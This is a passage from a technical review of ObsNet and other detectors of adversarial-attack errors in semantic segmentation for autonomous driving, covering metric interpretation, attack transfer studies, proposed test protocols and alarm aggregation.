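It may seem odd that a detector does better when someone attacks the images. But the attack changes the test, because it adds errors of the kind that ObsNet saw in training to the ordinary errors at edges and on small objects. The AUROC figures allow a rough estimate of how well each method handles the added errors. The AUROC for a mixed group of errors is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. If the attack leaves the scores of all other pixels alone, then

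$$A_{\text{attack}} = (1-s)\,A_{\text{no attack}} + s\,A_{\text{new}}$$

where $s$ is the share of all errors that the attack caused and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the AUROC on those errors alone. The supplement doesn't give $s$. It has to be at least 11%, because with a smaller share ObsNet's $A_{\text{new}}$ would exceed 100%. If it was 20%, the new errors had an AUROC of 95.8 with ObsNet, 79.6 with ConfidNet and the deep ensemble, and 74.9 with the softmax probability. For MC dropout the answer is 88.5 whatever the share, since its AUROC didn't change. The assumption is crude, because FGSM also shifts the scores of pixels in the square that keep their labels. Still, the estimate suggests that MC dropout found the attacker's errors about as well as it found ordinary ones.

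The other methods' results don't fit the idea that MC dropout's main weakness is the weights its runs share. Gaussian perturbation uses noisy copies of a single network, yet its FPR95 worsened by only 1.6 points. The deep ensemble's three networks share no weights, but its FPR95 worsened by 8.6 points, more than any other method's. One possible reason is that the methods were scored on different errors. Averaging 50 dropout runs or three networks changes some labels, and the supplement doesn't specify whether each method was scored on the errors in its own averaged labels or on those from the target network's single run.

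ConfidNet is the closest method in the table to a control for ObsNet. Both learn from the target network's mistakes, but ConfidNet trains without attacks. Its FPR95 rose by 6.2 points, while ObsNet's fell by 5.6, which suggests that training on attacked images made the difference. However, ConfidNet is also a much smaller network and receives less of the target network's activations, and either difference could also explain the gap. An ObsNet trained without attacks would be a better control. Besnier and colleagues trained one and tested it on the pasted animals, but they didn't include it in the table for attacked images.

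ObsNet also had an easier task than an observer would have on the road. It was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, a single FGSM step, applied inside random shapes in training and inside squares in testing. The supplement doesn't give the step size or the size of the squares, so it isn't clear how many labels the attack changed or how visible it was.

The paper also doesn't report repeated runs. The comparison between ObsNet with and without an attack presumably uses one trained observer, so only the random placement of the squares adds noise. The comparison with MC dropout also depends on how well that one training run went. In the earlier tests of attacked regions, switching the attack variant used in training changed FPR95 by up to 6.9 points. ObsNet's lead of 10.7 points is larger, so it probably was better than MC dropout on these images, but the exact size of the lead is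 uncertain.

### Whether MC dropout was overconfident

Besnier and colleagues write that their observer can detect the attacked area, "whereas the MC Dropout is overconfident", but they don't print an error map of an attacked image from either method. The maps in the supplement show ordinary CamVid scenes, and those in the main paper show out-of-distribution objects. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) does show the effect of an attack, though a different one, with entropy maps of a street scene before and after the attack hides the pedestrians. It also states that nobody had yet used uncertainty to detect attacks on segmentation, overlooking the ObsNet supplement from two years earlier.

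The only numbers that bear on confidence are those for adaptive calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Calibration error, no attack | Calibration error, attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObsNet | 0.370 | 0.423 | +0.053 |
| MC dropout | 0.443 | 0.483 | +0.040 |
| ConfidNet | 0.412 | 0.462 | +0.050 |
| Gaussian perturbation | 0.497 | 0.473 | −0.024 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.343 | 0.468 | +0.125 |
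| Softmax probability | 0.480 | 0.529 | +0.049 |

MC dropout's error is higher than ObsNet's in both columns, but it rose less. The measure also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Measuring calibration requires a probability, but MC dropout's score is an entropy. The paper doesn't explain how the entropy was converted into a probability, and a different conversion would give a different error.

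The remark could still be right, because FPR95 and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. If an attack halved every entropy value in an image, MC dropout would look far more confident, but both figures would stay the same. A vehicle with a fixed alarm threshold would miss many of the errors, because their entropy would fall below it. So MC dropout may have been overconfident in Besnier and colleagues' maps and still have ranked the pixels as well as before.

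The table does rule out a collapse like the one under glare. This is consistent with tests on classifiers, in which Feng and colleagues found that uncertainty was still useful after a single FGSM step but became misleading after 40 steps of PGD.

### Which pixels count as positive

FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Its value depends on whether "positive" means a wrong label or a right one, and Besnier and colleagues use the word both ways.

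If 20,000 of 100,000 pixels have wrong labels, the error rate is close to that on CamVid OOD, where the target network labels 81.8% of pixels correctly.

If wrongly labeled pixels count as the positives, each method has to flag 19,000 of the 20,000. ObsNet's FPR95 of 42.1 then means it also flags 42.1% of the 80,000 correctly labeled pixels, or 33,680, while MC dropout flags 42,240.

If correctly labeled pixels are the positives, each method has to accept 76,000 of the 80,000 correct pixels, so each falsely flags 4,000. The 42.1% is then the share of errors that ObsNet accepts, so it misses 8,420 of the 20,000 errors and flags 11,580. MC dropout flags 9,440.

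| Positive class | Method | Errors flagged | Correct pixels flagged | Flagged pixels that are wrong | Accepted pixels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | ObsNet | 19,000 | 33,680 | 36% | 2.1% |
| Wrong labels | MC dropout | 19,000 | 42,240 | 31% | 2.6% |
| Right labels | ObsNet | 11,580 | 4,000 | 74% | 10.0% |
| Right labels | MC dropout | 9,440 | 4,000 | 70% | 12.2% |

ObsNet does better than Monte Carlo dropout whether the positives are the wrongly labeled pixels or the correctly labeled ones, but an engineer would draw different conclusions from the two results. If the wrongly labeled pixels are the positives, ObsNet would have to flag more than half the image to catch nearly all errors, and a vehicle that ignored the flagged pixels would have little left to drive by. If the correctly labeled pixels are the positives, the map would stay mostly usable, but ObsNet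 would miss two in five errors.

The main paper's stated aim is a low false positive rate "while guaranteeing a given number of detected errors", so wrong labels are the positives here. Its passage on training uses "positive" in the opposite sense.

The citations suggest that correct labels are the positives. The paper takes FPR95 from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which defines it as the probability that an out-of-distribution image is mistaken for an in-distribution one. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis that tests ConfidNet on CamVid, defines FPR95 as the probability that an error is mistaken for a correct prediction.

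There is stronger evidence in another column of the supplement, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of the pixels picked out as positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the detector picks out. ObsNet's AUPR under attack is 97.7. That is impossible with an AUROC of 91.4 if the positives are errors that make up a fifth of the pixels. The best case for AUPR is a detector that ranks 91.4% of the errors above every correct pixel and the other 8.6% below all of them. Precision is then 100% for the first group and just under 20% for the second, so the area is

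$$0.914 \times 1 + 0.086 \times 0.19 \approx 0.93$$

To reach 97.7, errors would have to make up about three quarters of all pixels. If correct pixels are the positives, 97.7 is unremarkable.

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), which introduced ConfidNet, supports this reading. For the softmax probabilities of a SegNet on CamVid, it reports an AUPR of 48.5 with errors as positives and 96.4 with correct predictions as positives. Besnier and colleagues report 96.5 for the same method on unattacked images.

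This settles the question only for AUPR. But the positive class is unlikely to change between two columns of one table, so the lower half of the table above is probably the right one. The code that Besnier and colleagues published keeps its metrics in a separate file, where anyone comparing new results with theirs can check which class is treated as positive.

This confusion is common. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) describes papers that cite one another's FPR95 scores but compute the metric in opposite ways without saying so. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) found the same disagreement over which class is positive and notes that this choice affects AUPR but not AUROC.

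AUROC is therefore the safer figure to quote from this experiment. By this measure, ObsNet under attack puts a random wrong pixel and a random correct pixel in the wrong order 8.6% of the time, about a quarter less often than MC dropout (11.5%).

### Other images and the cost of 50 runs

Besnier and colleagues ran the attack test only on CamVid with SegNet as the target network. For other images and networks, they compared the two methods on unattacked scenes with OOD objects.

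| Test for OOD objects | FPR95, ObsNet | FPR95, MC dropout | AUROC, ObsNet | AUROC, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid OOD, SegNet | 44.6 | 49.3 | 90.9 | 90.1 |
| StreetHazards, SegNet | 44.7 | 45.7 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| BDD Anomaly, SegNet | 60.3 | 61.1 | 82.8 | 82.6 |
| BDD Anomaly, DeepLabv3+ | 58.8 | 60.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 |

Outside CamVid, ObsNet's lead in FPR95 is about one point. The main paper describes ObsNet as significantly better than all other methods on all three collections, but it reports no significance tests, and on BDD Anomaly the deep ensemble has the same FPR95 of 60.3. CamVid is the smallest of the three collections and the one where ObsNet does best relative to MC dropout, so its 10.7-point lead there is a poor guide to what its lead would be on attacked BDD images.

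Results on a public benchmark for road anomalies are very different. In Besnier and colleagues' repository, ObsNet is listed with an FPR95 of 26.7 and MC dropout with 69.5. The benchmark's mean F1 score rises when a detector marks whole objects and falls when it marks regions with nothing unusual. ObsNet scores 45.1 and MC dropout 4.3.

This may be partly because the benchmark counts only anomalous objects as positives. The ObsNet paper's own tests also count ordinary mistakes at object boundaries, and both methods find many of those. The benchmark entries may also use different target networks, which would make the comparison less direct. The comparison still suggests that a score that mixes all errors, as the attack test's does, can hide a large difference in how well two methods find one particular region.

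Fifty runs of MC dropout took 21 times as long as ObsNet. If the target network and its observer together processed ten images a second, MC dropout would finish one about every 2.1 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in that time. But the ratio depends on the number of runs. Two runs would take about as long as ObsNet, and in the glare study they did nearly as well as 50 on images without glare. The ObsNet paper doesn't report results for fewer than 50 runs. An engineer who doesn't have time for 50 runs should compare ObsNet with the two-run version, which may not be much worse than the 50-run version.

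### A test that would settle localisation

The supplement concludes that the observer is "the best method to capture the perturbed area", but the experiment instead measured how well each method detected the mislabelled region. Flagging a pixel that the attacker had changed without changing its label counted as an error.

An invented example shows how much detecting errors can differ from detecting tampering. Suppose the attacker changes a square of 10,000 pixels in an image of 100,000, and the target network then mislabels 6,000 pixels inside the square and 14,000 outside it. A perfect error detector flags those 20,000 pixels. As a detector of the attacked region, it finds 60% of the square and falsely flags 15.6% of the rest, for an AUROC of only 72%. A perfect tampering detector, which flags only the square, would have an AUROC of 62.5% in the supplement's test. ObsNet's 91.4 is therefore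 compatible with either excellent or mediocre localisation of the attacked region.

Few other studies fill the gap. *EGRNet* (2026) tests a segmentation network with a built-in attack detector on nine kinds of attack, but the detector only decides whether the image as a whole was attacked. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) is a better precedent because it reports both local and global AUROC on Cityscapes. One of its attacks altered the whole image and made the network misclassify 91% of the pixels. For that attack, the global AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 and the local AUROC was 0.90. Because every part of the image was altered, the local figure presumably refers to misclassified pixels, not altered ones.

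A direct test needs little more than the supplement's own set-up:

1. Attack a random square in every test image with FGSM and save the position of the square. Keep the clean image too, and make a third version in which the changes inside the square have the same size but random signs.
2. Run four detectors on all three versions: ObsNet, the same observer trained without attacks, and MC dropout with 2 and with 50 runs.
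3. For each image, compute the AUROC with the pixels inside the square as positives and those outside as negatives, then average over the images.
4. Repeat this with only those pixels inside the square that kept their correct labels.
5. Train each observer several times, draw new squares each time, and report the spread.

The clean images are needed because a square may happen to cover a crowd or a row of distant cars, where error maps have high scores even without an attack. Only the rise in AUROC from the clean version to the attacked one is evidence that the detector located the attack. The clean images would also show whether MC dropout can fairly be called overconfident, which requires its entropy to fall from the clean version to the attacked one where the attack has made a label wrong.

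The version with random signs tests whether a detector reacts to the attack or to any disturbance of that size. Random changes mostly cancel out inside the network, so most of the labels should stay the same. If ObsNet still gave the square high scores, it would be responding to noise rather than to the attack.

Step 4 is hardest for ObsNet because its training pushes the scores of such pixels towards zero. A high AUROC there would mean the map shows tampering even where it did no harm. An AUROC near 50% would mean the map shows only where the attack succeeded. That may be enough for a vehicle, but it is less than the supplement claims.

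The spread in step 5 should come from differences between images. CamVid's 233 test images contain millions of pixels, but neighbouring pixels in an attacked square are far from independent, and treating them as independent would make almost any difference look significant.

The attacker's step size should vary as well. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) attacked a segmentation network on Cityscapes with PGD at several strengths. For both the paper's method and an entropy score, detection improved as the strength rose from 1 to 4 but was worse at 16. With random noise, detection improved as the noise got stronger. A test at a single step size could therefore make either method look good or bad.

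Any such test that adds FPR95 should state which class is positive and how the figure combines the images. The segmentation version of FPR95 in TorchUncertainty, a current software library, requires the user to name the positive class. It computes the rate for each image separately and averages the results, so each image gets its own threshold, set using the correct labels. A vehicle has to use the same threshold for every frame, so pooling the pixels of all images gives a more realistic figure.

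## Testing detectors on attacks they were not trained on

Besnier and colleagues trained and tested ObsNet on single-step FGSM attacks. Its AUROC of 91.4% may not hold if an attacker uses another method. A tester can check this by changing the attack without retraining the observer.

### Changing one property of the attack at a time

The table lists five properties that a tester can vary, with ObsNet's training on CamVid as the starting point.

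| Property | ObsNet's training on CamVid | Values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | about 5 brightness levels | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels |
| Number of steps | 1 | 5, 20 and 100 |
| Goal | any wrong label | the label map of another scene; the right map without its pedestrians |
| Region | a random shape | a square; the whole image; a place far from the intended errors |
| Medium | values in the computer's memory | a saved image file; a printed patch in front of the camera |

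The tester changes one property and leaves the other four at their training values. If strength and number of steps changed together and detection got worse, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Each setting also needs its own score. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on nine attacks and 50% on a tenth averages 90.5%, but an attacker who can try several methods will settle on the tenth.

A different attack also changes how many labels are wrong. Maag and Fischer's *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* reports that DeepLabv3+ mislabelled 18% of the pixels in everyday photographs after one FGSM step of eight brightness levels, and 75% after ten smaller steps with the same overall limit. The errors an attack adds may be easier or harder to find than ordinary ones, so the tester should report the share of labels that the attack changed and compute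 a separate AUROC for those pixels.

The tester should also run MC dropout on the same images as a control, because its preparation involves no attacks. If ObsNet and MC dropout both do worse at 20 steps than at one, the 20-step attack is probably harder to detect in general. If only ObsNet does worse, its training was probably too narrow. The number of steps matters most for this comparison, because MC dropout did far worse on classifiers after 40 steps than after one. An observer that also failed on many-step attacks would lose much of its advantage over MC dropout.

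Saving an image as an ordinary file rounds every pixel value to a whole brightness level, while printing and photographing a pattern alters it much more. Either change can remove a faint trace that the detector relies on, and can also stop the attack from working.

### A detector trained on one attack and tested on others

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) measured how detection transfers between attacks on whole photographs, using a detector that resembles the observer. They froze a trained classifier and attached a small network that takes the activations from one of its layers and outputs the probability that the image has been attacked. They trained this detector on a clean and an attacked copy of every training image. Its labels recorded whether the image was attacked, whereas ObsNet's record whether the target network is wrong.

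The detector worked well when it was trained and tested on the same attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, it correctly labeled more than 80% of images as clean or attacked for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would have scored 50%. The attacks changed the images too little for people to notice.

A detector trained on a weak attack also detected stronger versions of it, but one trained on a strong attack often missed weaker versions. This is plausibly because a strong attack changes the activations so much that the detector can identify it without learning to recognise small changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same weakness in another trained detector. After training on FGSM, that detector also missed JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by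 a large amount.

Metzen and colleagues then trained one detector for each of five attacks and tested it on all five. The table gives the accuracies for larger photographs from ten classes of ImageNet. The iterative attacks repeat a gradient step, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Attacks marked "per value" limit or minimise the largest change to any single value, and those marked "total" limit or minimise the overall size of the change.

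| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM | Trained on iterative, per value | Trained on iterative, total | Trained on DeepFool, total | Trained on DeepFool, per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89 | 88 | 63 | 84 | 89 |
| Iterative, per value | 84 | 87 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Iterative, total | 66 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepFool, total | 61 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepFool, per value | 80 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 91 |

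The detector trained on FGSM lost only 5 points when the attacker took several steps with the same kind of limit, but 23 to 28 points when the kind of limit changed. It averaged 73% over the four attacks it was not trained on, while the detector trained on the per-value version of DeepFool averaged 86.5% over its own four. The higher average fits the result on strength, since DeepFool makes its changes as small as it can.

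The same comparison on CIFAR-10 came out differently, so DeepFool is not necessarily the best attack to train on. There, detectors trained on DeepFool did not transfer well to other attacks, while detectors trained on the iterative attacks transferred well to FGSM and fairly well to DeepFool. Detectors trained on FGSM did not transfer well to the iterative attacks. The two experiments used different classifiers and attached the detectors at different depths, so the best training attack may depend on the network.

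Training a detector on very weak attacks can also fail. On the ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on a weak version of the iterative attack with a total limit did no better than chance. A detector trained on a version three times as strong detected the weak one with 78% accuracy. Metzen and colleagues conclude that the weak attack is detectable, but that training directly on it stalled before the detector learned to recognize it.

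These results suggest where to look for trouble with ObsNet. Missing an attack too weak to change a label is no fault in ObsNet, which only has to find errors. The more serious risk is an attack with many tiny steps, which can change most of the labels while leaving activations unlike those in the observer's training. ObsNet's single-step training on CamVid used about five brightness levels, and a many-step attack needs far fewer. (Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who used the detector's own gradient, and detection fell close to chance until they trained on such attacks too.)

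### When the errors are far from the attacked region

ObsNet was trained and tested on attacks that changed the area where many of the errors were likely to appear. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann's attacker chooses one set of pixels to change and another set to mislabel, with no overlap. For example, the attacker might change only the road and buildings so that the network labels the cars as background. The attacker also tries to preserve every other label, and more than 98% of them stayed the same.

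The next table shows how well this worked on Cityscapes images of 512 by 1024 pixels, measured as the percentages of vehicle and person pixels that got the label the attacker wanted. The attacker had to keep a minimum distance from every vehicle and person.

| Target network | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
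| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN is an older design that labels each pixel mostly from the pixels around it. PSPNet, PSANet and DANet combine information from across the image, which makes them more accurate on clean images but also means that changing pixels far from a car can alter how they label it.

A person would probably notice the long-distance attacks. At a minimum distance of 100 pixels, the largest changes for these three networks were between a quarter and a third of the full brightness range. With no minimum distance, a change of about 1% of the range was enough to relabel 85% of the target pixels in PSPNet.

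Nakka and Salzmann also put one fixed patch in the middle of every image. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's labels but only 4% of FCN's. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that PIDNet-L, a newer network, also mislabelled pixels that the patch didn't cover.

An observer that predicts errors should mark the mislabelled cars in such a case and leave the altered road or building unmarked. Nakka and Salzmann had the same goal for their detector, arguing that for a vehicle, locating the danger matters more than finding its cause. But the observer's map would then be misleading as evidence of where someone tampered with the image. Suppose the attacker changes 5,000 pixels of a wall in an image of 100,000, and the network mislabels 10,000 pixels of cars elsewhere. A perfect error detector would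 mark only those 10,000 pixels, so its AUROC for finding the altered wall would be 45%, slightly worse than chance.

ObsNet has the information it would need to mark the cars, because it receives both the camera image, which still shows them unaltered, and the target network's activations, which have changed at the same place. However, it may not have learned to use this mismatch. Its training attacks can cause errors outside the random shape, but SegNet has no layer that pools information over the whole image, so most of those errors were probably close to that shape. Someone building an observer for PSPNet could add attacks with the loss restricted to a distant region, which takes only a second mask in the training program.

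The detector in this study compares the target network's activations with those from clean training images. For each class $c$ and layer $\ell$, it stores the average activation vector $\mu_c^\ell$ and, for all classes together, a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ that describes how the vectors normally vary. At position $j$, with activations $X_j^\ell$, the layer's score is

$$C(X_j^\ell) = \max_c \; -\left(X_j^\ell - \mu_c^\ell\right)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(X_j^\ell - \mu_c^\ell\right)$$

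The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so a very low score means that the activations don't resemble any known class. A logistic regression combines the layers' scores into a decision for each pixel, and another combines the sums of these scores into a decision for the image. Both regressions need attacked images for training.

The AUROC ranges below cover FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet.

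| What the attacker changes | What the attacker wants to mislabel | AUROC, whole image | AUROC, each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image | everything | 94–100 | 67–90 |
| One fixed central patch | everything | 92–100 | 89–98 |
| All roads, buildings and other static areas | vehicles and people | 90–100 | 87–92 |
| Small patches in static areas | vehicles and people | 87–100 | 82–94 |

Detecting that an image had been attacked was generally easier than locating the errors. The gap was widest for PSANet and DANet when the attack covered the whole image. The detector identified these attacked images perfectly, but its pixel scores were only 67% and 68%. Reporting only image-level AUROC can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector locates errors. Some of these figures differ between the paper and its supplement, which gives 75% instead of 67% for PSANet, so small differences in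 the table mean little.

Nakka and Salzmann trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, apparently with the same kind of attack in both parts. The central patch was identical in every image. Their results show that a detector can locate errors far from the attacked region, but not that it could do so for a new patch or a different attack method.

### Detectors that need little or no attack data

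Maag and Fischer tried to avoid dependence on one attack by using only the target network's output. For each pixel, let $p_1$ be the highest class probability and $p_2$ the second highest. They compute

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c, \qquad V = 1 - p_1, \qquad M = p_1 - p_2$$

and average each over the image. ($E$ is the entropy of a single ordinary run, without dropout.) They add the average probability of every class, which makes 22 numbers per image for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. Averaging discards all information about location, so the result is one decision per image.

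They compared several ways of turning these numbers into a decision:

- **A threshold on the average entropy.** This needs no training apart from the choice of the threshold.
- **Two outlier detectors.** A one-class support vector machine and a fitted ellipsoid each learn a boundary around the clean images and flag whatever lies outside it.
- **CrossA, a logistic regression.** Its training set contains clean images and one weak attack with a limit of two brightness levels. The tests use other attacks.

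The 2024 extension by Maag and colleagues adds a small network with two convolutional layers that takes the whole entropy map as input. The network trains on clean images and one weak attack, as CrossA does, and also gives one decision per image.

The 2023 tests covered DeepLabv3+ and HRNet on Cityscapes, and DeepLabv3+ on Pascal VOC. The attacks were the single-step and many-step versions of FGSM, one attack that makes the network output the label map of another scene, and one that removes pedestrians from the output. The extension tested five networks on Cityscapes, including the transformers SETR and SegFormer, and added three attack methods. In both studies, accuracy is the share of images that the detector correctly classifies as clean or attacked.

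In 2023, CrossA reached an accuracy of 96.89% in detecting the attack that hides pedestrians from DeepLabv3+. Maag and Fischer find this interesting because the attack changes few labels. But the attack's pattern covers the whole image and may change each value by up to 25 brightness levels. Maag and Fischer's entropy maps show high uncertainty in the attacked regions, and this uncertainty probably helped the detector.

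The best accuracies in the 2023 study reached 100%, and the 2024 extension reports an average of 89.36% over all attacks and networks. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because the studies tested 40 thresholds for each result and reported the best accuracy, whereas a vehicle's threshold must be set before an attack occurs.

The weak cases are more useful for choosing a test:

- **Single FGSM steps of low strength.** They change few labels, and therefore also change the averages very little.
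- **Many-step attacks that aim for any wrong label.** The network is often confident in these errors, so the average entropy can fall below its normal level, and a rule that only flags high entropy will miss the attack. An outlier detector can flag unusually low values as well.
- **Attacks that confidently produce another scene's label map.** In the 2024 tests on DeepLabv3+, the detectors had more difficulty with PGD and a precomputed pattern than with two other methods for the same goal, which left uncertain areas in the map.
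- **Transformers.** SETR and SegFormer often kept more of their labels under attack, and detection was less accurate too.

The many-step attack that aims for any wrong label matters most for the comparison with MC dropout. In the photograph tests, it did far more damage than a single-step attack, and the network was confident in the wrong labels, the same problem MC dropout had under PGD attacks on classifiers.

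In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) use a generator network to draw a new street scene from the finished label map. If the labels are badly wrong, the new picture looks very different from the camera image. To detect attacks, they compare the edges in the two pictures and compute a single score from the difference. To find unknown objects, they use a second network that marks the differences pixel by pixel. They train this network by giving known objects wrong labels, so training requires neither attacks nor pictures of unknown objects. The second network might also be able to map the errors an attack causes, but their attack detector works only on whole images.

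Spatial consistency, published by Xiao and colleagues in 2018, uses the target network to label many overlapping crops of the image separately. The labels should agree where two crops overlap, and an attack on the whole image tends to break this agreement. The version in Nakka and Salzmann's comparison used 50 pairs of crops, so like MC dropout it needs many runs of the target network.

Both methods depend on the attack changing much of the label map. The supplement to Nakka and Salzmann's study shows this for PSPNet with central patches of four sizes. The last three columns give image-level AUROC.

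| Patch, share of the image | Wrong labels | Spatial consistency | Resynthesis | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 3% | 57 | 55 | 100 |
| 2.3% | 10% | 62 | 70 | 100 |
| 4.0% | 27% | 65 | 89 | 100 |
| 9.0% | 84% | 87 | 100 | 100 |

An attack that hides one pedestrian changes far less than 10% of the labels, so spatial consistency and resynthesis are both unlikely to detect it. The perfect scores in the last column are less impressive because that detector was trained on attacked images that all had the same patch in the same place.

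*EGRNet*, from July 2026, has the simplest rule. It measures the overall size of the activations in one layer and flags an image if this differs from the average over clean training images by more than two standard deviations. For normally distributed values, this rule would flag 2 to 5% of clean images, depending on whether it also flags unusually low values. The check takes almost no computation. But the overall size may barely change if the attack affects only a small part of the image, and an attack can also rearrange the activations without changing their overall size.

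### Patches, posters and robot vision

Maag and Fischer also tested a patch attack designed for use on the street. They had trained their detectors on clean images and, in CrossA's case, a weak digital attack. The patch was harder to detect on DDRNet than on BiSeNet, where it caused errors in 36 percentage points more of the pixels. The paper lists these results under DeepLabv3+ and HRNet, the networks it used to train the detectors. As with resynthesis, the detectors responded mainly to the errors the attack caused, and a patch that hides one important object may cause few errors overall.

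*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) studies posters that make a vehicle's 3D object detector report objects that aren't there. As a defence, the study trains a small segmentation network to find the poster itself in the camera image, using the altered region as the training label. The defence then masks that region before the object detector runs.

The study tested the defence on two kinds of poster: AdvPoster, which is conspicuous, and AdvRoad, which looks like road surface. AdvPoster succeeded more often when there was no defence, but the defence stopped fewer of the AdvRoad attacks, which still succeeded 7.1 to 32.4% of the time across four settings, compared with 3.9 to 19.7% for AdvPoster. The paper attributes this to AdvRoad's resemblance to the road and the variety of its posters. A detector that learns to recognise tampering by its appearance can fail when the tampering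 looks ordinary. An observer that predicts errors might still flag the result if the disguised poster disturbs the target network's activations in a way the observer's training covered.

The March 2026 paper by Sharawy and colleagues on robot vision is much weaker evidence. They took ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two networks trained on ordinary photographs, and trained only the last layer of each to sort images into 100 classes. For the detector, they copied the weights of the first two classes into a two-way output, but they don't explain why those two classes should separate clean images from attacked ones. They claim their method is effective against various attacks, but the only attack they show is FGSM, and they did not test the detector on an attack left out of training.

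Its validation figures don't support the claim either, because they give almost no evidence of how well the method works. Over the first ten epochs, the accuracy of ResNet-50 was 0.7 nine times and 0.3 once, and ResNet-18 alternated between 0.7 and 1.0. In most epochs with an accuracy of 0.7, the average recall over the classes was 0.5. A two-class detector can get both scores by always choosing the class that about two thirds of the images belong to. The figures would even fit a validation set of three images.

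### What training on attacks buys and costs

None of these studies tests ObsNet. Besnier and colleagues tested it against single-step FGSM attacks confined to square regions of the image, and nobody appears to have published results for many-step attacks, hidden pedestrians, distant errors or printed patches. Any forecast of how it would handle these has to be based on results from similar detectors.

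The clearest benefit of training on attacked images is that a detector can learn to show where in an image the problem is. Nakka and Salzmann's detector learned from attacked examples to locate errors, and the poster detector learned from them to locate tampering. In the studies above, the methods that train only on clean images give one answer per image when used to detect attacks. If a vehicle's perception system fails to label one car, the vehicle needs the location of the error, and a correct warning about the whole image is much less useful.

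Training a detector on attacked images can make detection more or less reliable, depending on the target network. In the 2024 tests by Maag and colleagues, CrossA clearly beat the detectors trained only on clean images when the target networks were transformers. On DDRNet, CrossA did worse than those detectors, apparently because the only attack it was trained on, the weak FGSM attack, had too little in common with the other attacks on that network.

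ObsNet would most likely be good at detecting other attacks that take one or a few steps, but its performance on strong many-step attacks is uncertain. In Metzen and colleagues' ImageNet test, the loss from FGSM to the iterative attack was 5 points, which is encouraging, but the same transfer failed on CIFAR-10. Neither experiment involved segmentation.

A builder can reduce the risk by varying the training attacks, such as by mixing single-step and 20-step attacks and sometimes restricting the loss to a distant region. Training only on 20-step attacks would take about nine times as much computation as ObsNet's present training. This is practical on a dataset as small as CamVid, and it does not increase the running time on the road. Testing transfer still requires at least one kind of attack that the builder has not used for training or for choosing settings.

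Even a varied set of training attacks can't include attacks that haven't been invented yet. An outlier detector on the target network's average probabilities would be easy to add, because the target network already computes those probabilities and the detector needs no attacked images for training. It can't locate errors and will miss small ones, but it could flag an image in which a many-step attack has made the target network unusually confident while the observer's map shows no errors.

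## Turning the detector's output into an alarm and a driving response

To determine whether a vehicle should brake, a program condenses the error map, which scores every pixel, into one number per frame or region and compares that number with a threshold. Either step, if done poorly, can make the alarm unreliable even when the detector is good.

### Averaging over the right pixels

The simplest alarm uses the mean score of the whole frame, but it works poorly because error maps also have high scores at object boundaries and on distant objects. Three invented frames of 100,000 pixels each illustrate the problem.

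| Frame | Scores in the error map | Mean of the frame | Highest mean in any 50 × 50 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.08 everywhere | 0.080 | 0.08 |
| Crowd on the pavement | 0.40 on 30,000 pixels, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| Empty road, attacked | 0.80 on one square of 2,500 pixels, 0.08 elsewhere | 0.098 | 0.80 |

Any threshold on the mean that catches the attacked frame also flags the crowd. The last column puts the frames in the right order. It slides a window $W_j$ over the error map $u$ and keeps the highest average:

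$$a = \max_j \frac{1}{|W_j|}\sum_{i \in W_j} u_i$$

It also gives the position of the window, which a planner needs.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared this and other ways of reducing an uncertainty map to one number. Most of the maps came from MC dropout, and the task was to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones in ten settings, mostly medical and biological. The plain mean was close to guessing in six of the ten. It still worked on the one pair of street-scene datasets, where the task was to separate real scenes from the video-game scenes used to train the networks. There the whole image changes, which suits an average. A local attack is more like the microscope images of unfamiliar organisms, where the uncertainty formed clusters and the window maximum beat the mean. In many other settings the two did about equally well.

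Another common choice, the average of all scores above a fixed threshold, can fall when the map gets worse. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and 1,000 pixels score 0.9, so the average is 0.9. If an attack then raises another 3,000 pixels from 0.4 to 0.6, the average falls to 0.675.

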